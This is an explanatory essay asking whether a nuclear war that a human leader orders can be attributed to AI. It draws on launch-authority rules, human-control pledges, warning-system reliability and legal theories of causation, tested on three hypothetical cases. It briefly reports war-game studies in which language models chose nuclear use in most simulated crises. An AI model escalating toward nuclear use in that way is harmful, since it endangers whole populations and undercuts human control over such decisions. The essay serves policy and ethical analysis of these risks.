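# Can a nuclear war that leaders choose be attributed to AI? Proximate cause, distant cause and changes in probability

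## How AI can shape a launch decision that a person makes

Several of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared that a person, not a machine, will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) can still influence that decision by changing what leaders fear, what their staffs tell them and how long they have to think. Lawyers, philosophers and risk analysts disagree about whether a war that a leader chose in those conditions would be attributable to AI. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, June 2026), the defence analyst Peter Singer (not the philosopher) wrote that AI "is not going to start a nuclear war anytime soon" but is making it more likely that humans will.

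The two halves of that claim rest on different ideas of attribution. Under the first, a war is attributed to whoever's act begins it, so a war that a president orders belongs to the president, whatever software the staff was running. The second compares the chance of war with AI to the chance without it. Suppose that AI doubled the yearly chance of nuclear war, and that a person gave the order every time. AI would then have started none of the wars, but on average half of them would not have happened without it. Singer can therefore consistently offer the first half of the claim as good news and the second as bad.

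Singer was arguing against studies in which language models play war games. In the best known, from King's College London, the models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. He replies that no government will let a model decide whether to launch, because an opponent could feed it false data, there are no past nuclear exchanges to train it on, and politicians do not hand over decisions that important. He also cites a survey of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. The political reason seems the most likely to last, since engineers may yet make models harder to fool. But these arguments are about delegating the decision to AI, and they don't address a leader who makes the decision using evidence that software gathered.

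### Who may give the order, and how soon

In the United States the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, and no other official has a veto. The British prime minister and the French president hold the same power. Russia's president has the authority to order a launch, but the defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, and outsiders disagree about whether the system requires their consent. According to AI Frontiers, China's "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves the order for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party's general secretary. In India and Pakistan, councils chaired by the prime minister make the decision. North Korea's leader has sole command, but a 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system, and it does not make clear who or what would carry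 out the strike.

The time such a person has to decide depends on the weapon and on what the leader wants to do before it lands. A long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. If sensors and staff need five minutes to detect and report a launch, and crews need ten to receive an order, check it and fire before the warheads arrive, a half-hour flight leaves 15 minutes for deliberation and a 15-minute flight leaves none. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoir *An American Life* (1990) that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

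### What states have promised

The best-known promise dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that it was the first time the two countries had made the statement, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Singer reasonably reads it as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, but the statement does not define control or set up any means of checking.

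A month later the US defence act for fiscal 2025 became law. Its relevant passage, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is a statement of policy with no procedure or penalty attached. It provides that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The word "execution" limits this principle to the last step, at which people carry out an order, and the section supports using AI to secure early-warning networks and improve planning. The United States, Britain and France had promised more in a joint 2022 paper, which also called for human control and involvement in the actions critical to *informing* a decision to use nuclear weapons. Even that wording would allow an officer to pass on a machine's assessment without any means of testing it.

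Since then, states have repeated the general idea but resisted a binding form of it. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are gone. The UN record gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine. An earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) observe in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which puts China among the abstainers. Three of the opponents had made their own promise of human control three years earlier,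 so the votes against the resolution suggest that opponents prefer to define human control for themselves, not that they support machine launch.

The record for 2026 is similar. In September China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). On 19 November the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a joint declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI. That same day Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that two of the three signatories, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, were far apart on AI rules. A day later the US treasury secretary,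 Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi shared the view that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers more operations than the Lima sentence did, but Bessent's account did not mention nuclear weapons. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, as WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported.

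### What the promises leave out

Armed forces already use AI as a decision-support system, which sorts information or recommends actions for a person who makes the final choice. In the 2026 war with Iran, US and Israeli forces used it to track hundreds of thousands of moving parts and assign targets. US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, according to AI Frontiers. Iran used AI to track tankers and helicopters. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) confirm that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran, and they judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" for now.

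AI can play a part in a launch decision without making it. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps to interpret vast streams of data. This seems to conflict with Singer's view that militaries are not integrating AI into nuclear decisions, unless "decision" means only the final yes or no. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to if leaders rely on assessments that AI produced, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they need AI to keep up.

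Singer names three ways AI raises the risk: arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. Roughly speaking, arms racing affects a leader's decision through fear, miscalculation through the information the leader has, and machine speed through the time available to decide.

### Fear of a rival's lead

Singer argues in AI Frontiers that leaders see the AI race as all or nothing. They fear that a rival who pulls ahead will stay ahead for good, and they cannot be sure which way of using AI they should compete on. States have competed in arms races before without assuming that coming second meant ruin. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships to Germany's 17, and Germany remained a threat at sea. China deters the United States today with about 600 warheads against 3,700. These beliefs about AI explain a good deal of insecurity, but they do not yet explain why anybody would choose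 war over a bargain, since war harms both sides.

The standard explanation of why rational leaders go to war comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting is destructive, some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both states better off than a war would. If rational leaders fight anyway, something must keep them from reaching that division or from trusting it. One such obstacle is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to stay moderate, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this in advance. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) identifies a mechanism common to several such cases, in which power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot concede enough beforehand to make waiting worthwhile for the declining one.

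In an example with invented numbers, two states dispute something worth 100 to each. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6 and a war next year with probability 0.2. Each side would suffer losses worth 20 in a war, whenever it happened.

- Fighting today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the declining state.
- Fighting next year is worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so from then on the rival can offer next to nothing and the declining state can do no better by refusing.
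- The rival can hand over at most 10 before the shift. Waiting is therefore worth about 10.

An even split that lasted would give each side 50, which is more than either would get from fighting: 40 for the declining state and 20 (0.4 × 100 − 20) for its rival. Both would agree to such a split, but the declining state would be foolish to trust that it would last. So the declining state attacks, even though it has the facts right and does not want war for its own sake.

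The result depends heavily on how much damage war would do. If the damage to the declining state is 55 instead of 20, fighting today is worth only 5 and waiting is better. A nuclear war would do more damage than almost any prize is worth, so the argument leads to nuclear war only if the leader believes that a strike could stay limited or disarm the rival, or that being second in AI would be about as bad as the war itself.

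*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, gives reasons for that last belief. The three argue that if one state came close to building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, its rivals would face a threat to their survival. The state might keep control of the system and dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore act first, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on the project and possibly going as far as physical attacks on its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They hope it will deter states from rushing to build superintelligence, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

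Their premise is close to Fearon's and Powell's, that whoever waits loses the power to act later. They use it to recommend a deterrent, while Fearon and Powell used it to explain how wars begin. They do not propose a nuclear first strike. Bombing a data centre would lead to nuclear war only if the conflict escalated or a leader thought that conventional sabotage would fail. An AI lead that intelligence services overestimate can frighten a leader as much as a real one, and Singer notes how quickly American commentators called the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment".

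### Information that is wrong or that nobody can check

Warning of a missile launch passes through several stages before a leader makes a decision. Satellites and radars detect heat or movement. Software and operators determine whether the signal is a missile. Analysts combine it with other intelligence, officers judge what it means, and someone briefs the leader. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), US warning systems are already partly automatic but rely on people to interpret the data. AI could be used at nearly every stage.

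AI could well help to prevent false warnings of a missile attack. Agahi describes software, which Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks. Other systems might compare a launch's infrared signature with known ones, or detect faulty sensors. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms. So it is not obvious that AI raises the number of false warnings overall. The worry is how convincing the remaining ones will be.

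Fused intelligence adds to that worry. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that combines satellite, radar and other data and finds connections that analysts might miss. Combining sources is valuable if their errors are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on a given night of crisis is 1 in 1,000, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of nights without one. When the system gives a warning, the probability of a real attack is about 50%. If a second system of the same quality independently gives a warning too, the probability rises to about 99.9%. But if the second system only reanalyzes the first system's data, the probability stays at about 50%, even though the leader sees two sources in agreement. A fused display can make it hard for the leader to tell whether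 the two warnings are independent.

The software may also identify an object correctly but misjudge what it means. A missile in flight could be a test, an accident or an attack on someone else, and Agahi points out that telling these apart takes political and military context that AI may lack. Experiments on people who receive advice from AI are relevant to how well a leader or an officer would notice such a mistake.

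Deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images fabricated with AI, reach leaders from outside the warning system. They can show a mobilisation that never took place or a rival leader announcing a strike. AI Frontiers reports that such material has already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. A forged video is unlikely to set off a launch by itself, because radar would not show an attack. It could do more harm if, before an ambiguous signal arrives, it has already raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack. In the example above, a leader who thought an attack ten times more likely before the alarm, at 1 in 100, should conclude that the same single alarm is 91% likely to be real.

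### Time, and the fear of losing one's forces

A short warning matters most to a leader who expects to lose the ability to retaliate. If a state's missiles sit in silos that the other side can hit, its leader may think that they must be launched before the incoming warheads land, which means acting on a warning that no explosion has yet confirmed. A state with submarines safely at sea can wait and still retaliate. AI could therefore increase the pressure to launch quickly by helping weapons arrive with less notice, or by helping an opponent find submarines and mobile launchers that used to be safe. Even a leader who only suspects that the submarines are no longer hidden has a new reason to hurry.

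Singer concentrates on the first, especially boost-glide weapons such as Russia's Avangard, which ride up on a rocket and then glide and manoeuvre towards the target. He writes in AI Frontiers that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify a strike and weigh a response, and that a hypersonic weapon cuts this to less than ten. He adds that leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that the most dangerous American proposals of the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its first days and were dropped as discussion continued.

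Fifteen to thirty minutes is closer to a missile's flight time than to the time a leader has to decide, and Reagan's six minutes shows that decision times under ten minutes predate any AI-enabled weapon. Glide weapons are not much faster than ballistic missiles, as Singer says. Their low path keeps them below the horizon of ground radars until late, but satellites can still detect the hot rocket that launches them. Cameron Tracy and David Wright, in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2020), calculated that a ballistic missile on a flattened path could arrive sooner than a glider, and that existing satellites could observe a glider for much of its flight. A state with such satellites therefore mainly has less time to confirm the attack and work out where the weapon is going, while a state that depends on ground radar loses far more of its warning time.

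It is also unclear how much of this is due to AI. Singer counts adaptive control and advanced navigation as AI-enabled, but manoeuvring warheads existed before modern machine learning. His argument is more convincing as an account of how shorter and vaguer warning affects a decision than as a measurement of how much warning time AI has removed.

### Kinds of cause, and three cases

Three terms help to separate the claims people make about such a war. A *but-for cause* is something without which the outcome would not have happened. Many things meet this definition. Without the invention of the rocket, for example, there would be no missile war, but few people would blame the inventor. A *proximate cause* is one close enough to a harm for law or common judgement to hold it responsible. Closeness is partly a matter of judgement, not only of time or distance. A *distal cause* lies further back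 in the chain and works through later events or other people's choices. It can also be a but-for cause, as the rocket is. In the first half of his statement, Singer denies that AI will be the proximate cause of a nuclear war. In the second half, he treats AI as what analysts call a risk factor, something that changes the probability of a catastrophe but need not be its immediate cause.

Three hypothetical cases separate the ways AI can shape a launch decision. In each case, nobody who built the AI wants a war, a leader with full legal authority gives the order, no machine can launch a weapon, and the state keeps all its promises of human control.

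In the **Fear case**, a leader receives accurate intelligence that a rival is building AI that, within a year, will let it find and disable the leader's nuclear forces. Talks fail because the rival can't offer a guarantee that would still bind it once it has this ability. The leader takes three weeks, listens to advisers who disagree, and orders a nuclear strike on the rival's main computing centres to stop it from gaining the ability. The rival retaliates. No AI system advised the leader or distorted the information the leader relied on.

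In the **Information case**, an AI system that combines satellite and radar data reports with high confidence that nuclear missiles are on their way, when there are none. Two officers pass the report on without finding the fault. The leader has 20 minutes to decide. He asks whether the system is reliable and hears, truthfully, that it has never raised a false alarm. He orders a retaliatory launch, which he would not have done without the report.

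In the **Time case**, an opponent fires glide weapons with conventional warheads at an airfield during a crisis. AI guidance helps the weapons avoid detection until late in their approach. The leader's sensors work, but they cannot show what the weapons carry or where they will land, and no AI system interprets the data for her. She has six minutes before the weapons could destroy the silos that hold most of her country's nuclear missiles, and she launches. If she had had half an hour, her staff would have seen the weapons turn towards the airfield, and she would not have launched.

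## The view that a free and informed choice makes the war the leader's own

In each of the three cases, a person with full legal authority gave the order. On one view, if the leader's act was free, deliberate and informed, responsibility for the war begins with that act and does not extend to whatever prompted it. AI might still be a but-for cause of such a war, as the rocket is, but the leader would be the proximate cause.

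The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this view its standard form in *Causation in the Law* (1959; second edition 1985). Judges often say that they decide questions of cause by common sense, and Hart and Honoré tried to state the principles behind it. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers 2018) discusses one of their examples. Somebody throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. The flames have almost died when a stranger pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. There would have been no fire without the cigarette, yet Hart and Honoré thought that people would name the stranger's act as the cause. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, people would name the cigarette. The breeze and the petrol have much the same physical effect, so the difference must lie in the stranger's choice.

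### What counts as a free and informed act

Lawyers speak of an *intervening act* when a later person's act comes between an earlier cause and the harm, and may end the earlier party's responsibility. Under Hart and Honoré's rule it does end it if the act is free, deliberate and informed, and if the person means to exploit the situation that the earlier party created. How likely the act was makes no difference. A thief who takes a wallet from an unlocked car causes the loss, even in a street where thefts happen every night. (Courts that ask whether the later act was foreseeable can reach a different answer.)

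According to Summers, Hart and Honoré required in their first edition that the person intend the very consequence that followed. In the second edition they called this a mistake and required only that the person treat the situation as an opportunity or occasion for acting. A leader who orders a limited strike may not want the nuclear exchange that follows, but under the later wording the leader's act can still be the point at which responsibility begins.

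The earlier party can remain responsible when the later person's choice is not free or not informed. A person who acts under a threat, in an emergency or a panic, or because of a legal or moral duty does not act freely in Hart and Honoré's sense. A person who is deceived or mistaken about the relevant facts does not make an informed choice.

One reason a choice has this effect, when a gust of wind does not, is respect for people as agents who decide what they do. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, in a passage that the Court of Appeal quotes in *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), wrote that urging people to do something may make it far more likely that they will do it, but does not cause them to act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. Honoré gave another reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains with the example of a student who passes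 an examination. The student could not have passed without parents, teachers and perhaps a doctor. If all of them had an equal claim to the result, it would not be specially the student's, and people would lose their sense of which successes and failures were their own. The rule also leaves everybody freer, since without it a shopkeeper might have to answer for whatever a customer chose to do with a kitchen knife.

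These reasons apply especially to war. A president who ordered a nuclear strike could blame a rival's AI, the staff's AI or the speed of an opponent's weapons. If such pressures were enough to shift responsibility to someone else, few rulers in history would be responsible for the wars they chose, because rulers have nearly always had frightening rivals and bad advice. Nuclear-armed states also promise human control partly so that a person will be accountable. It would be strange to require a human decision for that reason and then treat it as merely an effect of the systems around the leader.

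### Kennedy, Pagett and Field

The English case *R v Kennedy* shows how the rule works. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Bosque, who had paid for it. Bosque injected himself, stopped breathing and died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2005. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed it in 2007. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user takes the drug freely and dies, it answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Although Kennedy had prepared the syringe, Bosque knew what was in it and was free not to inject it.

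*R v Pagett* (1983) reached the opposite result. David Pagett held a pregnant 16-year-old, Gail Kinchen, in front of him as a shield and fired a shotgun at armed police. The officers fired back and killed her. They fired deliberately and Pagett did not control them, but the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction. Drawing on Hart and Honoré, the judges held that a reasonable act of self-preservation, or an act done to carry out a legal duty, does not break the chain of causation when the accused's conduct caused that act.

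Kennedy and Pagett were each separated from a death by one human act, so closeness cannot explain the different results. Bosque could have refused the heroin and simply gone without it, whereas the officers could have held their fire only by leaving themselves exposed to a man who was shooting at them.

The murder prosecution of Benjamin Field dealt more fully than either of these cases with how well informed a person must be. Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, persuaded him to change his will, and gave him strong whisky, hoping that he would die. Farquhar died after taking the whisky and a sedative. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that he had not made an informed choice to drink, because he believed that he was with someone who cared for him. In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky and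 that Field's hidden wish did not change the drink. The panel would have decided differently if Field had secretly given him the sedative, since the whisky would then have been much more dangerous than Farquhar knew. The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal in December, holding that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether Farquhar's decision broke the chain of causation, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. On the April panel's reasoning, a choice can be uninformed if the person does not know a fact that makes the act more dangerous, but not merely because they do not know somebody else's motives.

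### Gewirth's terrorists

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth used a similar rule to reach a moral conclusion in *Are There Any Absolute Rights?* (1981). In his example, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a large city unless a lawyer named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth holds that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to be tortured to death by him, and that Abrams is not responsible for the deaths if the terrorists then destroy the city.

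That last step depends on what Gewirth calls the principle of the intervening action, which Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) quotes. Under this principle, a person whose conduct is causally connected with a harm has no moral responsibility for it if someone else acts in between, knows the relevant circumstances, and either intends the harm or produces it recklessly. Abrams's refusal cannot destroy a city, because the terrorists still have to set off the weapons, and they know what they are doing. Gewirth also used the principle to defend Martin Luther King against critics who blamed him for the violence that followed civil rights marches, arguing that the responsibility lay with King's opponents, who chose to respond with violence.

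The principle excuses too much, though the example of King makes it attractive. Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests it by changing the terrorists' demand. Suppose they had asked Abrams for something trivial, such as a public apology, and he had refused out of pride. The city would still burn only through their act, so the principle would clear him completely, which can't be right. Green also considers what follows if Abrams gives in and kills his mother. His knowing and intentional act then comes between the terrorists' threat and her death, so the principle, read literally, would relieve the terrorists of responsibility for a killing they demanded.

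Hart and Honoré can avoid this second result because, in their account, coercion prevents Abrams's act from being free. This makes theirs the better version of the principle. They still need to explain separately why Abrams would be to blame for refusing the apology. He did not cause the explosion in their sense, but he had an easy way to prevent it and a duty to do so. Similarly, an AI company might be at fault for failing to take an easy precaution against a war that a leader freely chose, even if the company did not cause the war.

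### Giving a reason and causing an event

The legal rule reflects an idea about what it means to influence a person. The British philosopher R.G. Collingwood distinguished several senses of "cause" in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940). In the sense that applies to free and deliberate acts, causing people to do something means giving them a motive to do it. For example, a solicitor's letter causes a man to pay a debt, and bad weather causes a walker to turn back. Such a cause consists of a situation that the person knows or believes to exist and a purpose that the person has. Rain would not cause a walker to turn back if he were happy to get wet. On this account, a rival's AI could cause a leader to go to war only through the leader's own beliefs and aims, and the act would still be free.

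Hart and Honoré developed the point by discussing "interpersonal transactions", in which one person induces another to act. The second person must understand what the first has said or done, treat it as at least part of the reason for acting, and form the intention to act only afterwards. The first person must also intend the second to do the act, unless the first is merely giving advice. We can find out whether this happened by asking about the second person's reasons, without relying on a general law. If frost burst a pipe, similar pipes should burst in similar frosts, but a letter can have persuaded one debtor to pay even if another debtor threw the same letter away.

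The argument that AI induced a war is therefore weak. The rival in the Fear case does not want a strike or try to bring one about. Its AI project gives the leader a reason to attack, much as a full till gives someone a reason to steal.

Reasons may still be causes. Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person may have several reasons for an act but do it because of only one, and that the best explanation of this "because" is that the reason caused the act. A leader might both fear a rival's AI and want to win an election. The claim that only the fear moved the leader to start the war looks like a causal claim. If Davidson is right, the distinction between giving someone a reason and causing an event cannot rule out AI as a cause of the war. At most, it shows that people who act on such reasons are usually still responsible for what they do.

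### The case against stopping at the choice

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that one person could cause another's voluntary act. In "Causing Voluntary Actions", reprinted in *Doing and Deserving* (1970), he compared such acts to the firing of a gun. If a slight touch sets somebody off, most of the explanation lies in that person's character, but if it takes enormous pressure, much of the explanation lies in the pressure, and the act belongs partly to whoever applied it. In *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), the criminal lawyer Antje du Bois-Pedain develops this idea and applies it to the case of a woman named Wallace, who threw acid over a former lover. His wounds never healed properly. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful, and doctors gave him a fatal injection.

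His decision and the doctors' were about as deliberate and informed as decisions can be. Under the plain wording of Hart and Honoré's rule, Wallace seems not to have caused his death. Du Bois-Pedain argues that she did, since he wanted to die only because she had ruined his life. The Court of Appeal thought that a jury could reach that conclusion, but the jury convicted Wallace of causing grievous bodily harm with intent rather than murder, and she received a life sentence.

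A defender of the rule can reply that constant and incurable pain left the man without a free choice. That may be correct, but it stretches the meaning of "free". Du Bois-Pedain finds the same problem in other cases. In a case with Pagett's facts, the officer's shot was voluntary enough to support a civil claim for negligence, yet the criminal court did not treat it as a free act that relieved Pagett of responsibility. The Lords, however, treated Bosque, a drug user taking heroin, as fully autonomous. One can defend each result, but it is harder to believe that judges first determined whether each act was free and only then decided who was responsible.

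Michael Moore, an American legal philosopher, objects on different grounds. In *The Metaphysics of Causal Intervention* (2000) and *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), he treats causation as a natural relation that exists independently of the law. Human choices have causes like everything else, so he sees no reason why causal influence should stop at a choice. He thinks it fades gradually instead. Supposing that choices have no causes would not justify Hart and Honoré's account either, because a careless act is as much a product of free will as a deliberate one, but in their account only the deliberate act ends an earlier person's responsibility.

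There are two good replies to Moore. Williams, as du Bois-Pedain reports, accepted that scientists can study human behaviour as the effect of causes, but said that the rule was about who must answer for what, not a theory about the universe. John Gardner, in a draft encyclopedia entry also called *Causation in the Law*, was less willing to give up the word "cause". He argued that historians and lawyers may draw real causal distinctions that physicists have no use for, and that even physicists may need some idea of an agent to explain what causes do.

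Williams's reply is the safer one, but it is a large concession, because a rule that concerns only who must answer for the war cannot also show that AI made no difference to whether the war happened. Someone who says "the leader chose it, so AI didn't cause it" is using a conclusion about responsibility to settle what caused the war, which needs a separate argument.

### Blame without causation

A person who influences someone else's free choice can still be criminally liable for the result. The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish explained how in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). Suppose that one man pays another to commit a murder. If the killer's free choice is the cause of the death, the man who paid did not cause it. But he is liable as an accomplice, because he intentionally encouraged a crime that the killer then committed. His liability derives from the killer's. Kadish regarded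 complicity and causation as separate grounds for responsibility, and thought that criminal law needs complicity because a person who influences a free act does not count as causing it.

Gardner did not accept the separation. He thought that an accomplice usually does contribute causally to the death, but indirectly, through the killer. The disagreement makes little practical difference in most trials, because the accomplice and the killer are both liable either way.

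Few of the people who build military AI would count as accomplices, though. An accomplice has to mean to help or encourage the wrong, and nobody in the three cases wants a war. A company could be complicit if it supplied targeting software to a leader it knew was planning an unlawful attack, and meant to help. For ordinary designers and rival governments, any liability would need another basis, such as a duty to test a warning system properly. Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that a person who carelessly gives others an opportunity to do harm may have to answer for the result. So the claim that a war is the leader's own is compatible with strict rules about what companies may sell and what armed forces may install.

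### Whether people judge this way

Hart and Honoré relied on their own sense of how people talk, which psychologists have since tested. McClure, Hilton and Sutton (2007) gave people versions of the forest fire story, and Summers reports that participants rated a person who revived the flames as a more important cause than a wind that did so. They also rated a person who started the fire as a more important cause than lightning that did.

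In *Judgments of Cause and Blame*, David Lagnado and Shelley Channon (2008) gave participants short stories in which a chain of events led to a bad outcome, such as a death after an overdose. They varied whether an event in the chain was an intentional act, an unintentional act or a physical event, and whether it came early or late. Participants rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than the other two, and later events as more so than earlier ones. A launch order is both intentional and late, so people are likely to single it out partly because of its timing, and not only because the leader chose it freely.

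Denis Hilton, John McClure and Robbie Sutton (2010), in *Selecting Explanations from Causal Chains*, separated these influences with stories about a car, an avalanche and a train. People tended to prefer the most recent cause when every event in the chain was physical, but when the distant cause was a human act, they traced the outcome back through the recent physical event to the person. In a second experiment, the causes people chose matched their judgements of whether the cause was sufficient for the outcome more closely than their judgements of whether the two went together. These results fit Hart and Honoré's idea that people look for a human choice and stop when they find one. They don't show what people do when one choice leads to another, as in an arms race.

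Studies of manipulation come closer to that question. In *Manipulating Morality*, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) described to participants people who did wrong under a constraint that a third party had created. Participants blamed these people less if the third party had intended the wrongful act, but only if the act closely matched what the third party intended. A further study traced the effect to changes in judgements of cause. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) tested which part of manipulation matters in seven experiments. Participants' judgements of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed the person's mental states, so that the person's beliefs and wishes no longer made the usual difference to the outcome.

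These results suggest that people would excuse a leader whom someone had deliberately tricked into war, for instance with a deepfake of a rival announcing an attack. They give less reason to expect leniency when nobody wanted the war. In the Information case, the leader has false beliefs but reasons normally, which is quite different from having his mind bypassed. People might therefore hold him more responsible than Hart and Honoré would.

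A different experiment, by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), raises a doubt about this whole line of evidence. They told participants about a professor and an administrative assistant who each took a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Both usually took pens, but only assistants had permission. Summers reports that on a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, against −1.2 for the assistant, although their physical contributions were the same. Breaking a rule may make it easier to imagine the person acting otherwise, or people may blame the professor first and call him the cause as a result. If the second explanation is right, a finding that people see the leader as "the cause" of a war may mainly reflect that they blame the leader.

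The sample was small, apparently 18 people, but Summers says that many other studies have found the same effect. He also found support for the condition that an act must be informed, but conflicting results on whether its consequences must be intended. As of 2018 he knew of no experiments on people who act in a panic or under a duty, the conditions that matter most in the Time case. Even perfect evidence of how people commonly judge responsibility would not show that their judgements are a fair basis for assigning it.

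### The three cases

In the Fear case, the principle attributes the war to the leader. The intelligence was accurate and the decision followed three weeks of argument, so the choice was informed and fully deliberate. Only whether it was free is open to dispute. The leader could claim to have acted in self-preservation and from a duty to protect the country, which are both among Hart and Honoré's exceptions, but almost any leader who starts a war could claim the same. *Pagett* suggests a limit on these exceptions, since the officers were returning fire and their response had to be reasonable. Here the danger was up to a year away, the rival had not attacked, and the leader responded with a nuclear strike. AI only gave the leader a motive in Collingwood's sense.

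The rival's retaliation was also a deliberate act, and without it there would have been no exchange. But the rival was responding to an attack. Under *Pagett*, the leader who struck first is responsible for the retaliation to the extent that it was a reasonable defence. If every deliberate act broke the chain of causation, that leader could blame the rival for everything after the first strike.

In the Information case, the leader believed that he was retaliating, when in fact he was starting a war against a country that had done nothing. Someone might object, with Farquhar's whisky in mind, that he knew what a nuclear launch was. But he was mistaken about what his own act was, which is much graver than being wrong about a companion's motives. His act therefore does not break the causal chain, and neither do the acts of the two officers, who made the same mistake. Responsibility can pass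 back to the people who built, tested and installed the system.

The principle removes an obstacle to holding them responsible, but someone still has to show that they did something wrong. The software cannot be held responsible instead, because in modern law only people and bodies such as companies and states can bear legal responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If the designers took every reasonable care, a war may begin with an AI error for which no one is responsible. The leader may still be responsible for his own choices to rely on the system and to retaliate. *Pagett* shows that holding an earlier person responsible for the result of an act need not excuse the person who performed it. How much leaders in his position know about such systems is a question of evidence, and the answer could strengthen or weaken the case for holding him responsible.

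The Time case is harder. The weapons were real, and the leader knew that she did not know what they carried. She was uncertain rather than mistaken, and people often make informed choices under uncertainty. But she had six minutes, most of her country's missiles were at risk, and she had a duty to defend the country. Her act was not free in the required sense if launching was a reasonable response to that emergency, but it was free if a reasonable leader would have waited for the weapons to land. Applying the principle therefore requires judging what she ought to have done, and people who disagree about nuclear strategy will disagree about that.

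Even if her act did not break the causal chain, responsibility would not pass directly to AI, because the opposing leader chose to fire the glide weapons. He knew what they carried, used them in a crisis and was not under comparable time pressure. He did not intend a nuclear war, so under Hart and Honoré's first edition his act might not have ended the responsibility of those who acted before him. Under their second edition it could, and the people who designed the guidance system would be one free choice further removed from the war than he was.

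## The view that a foreseeable choice does not end earlier responsibility

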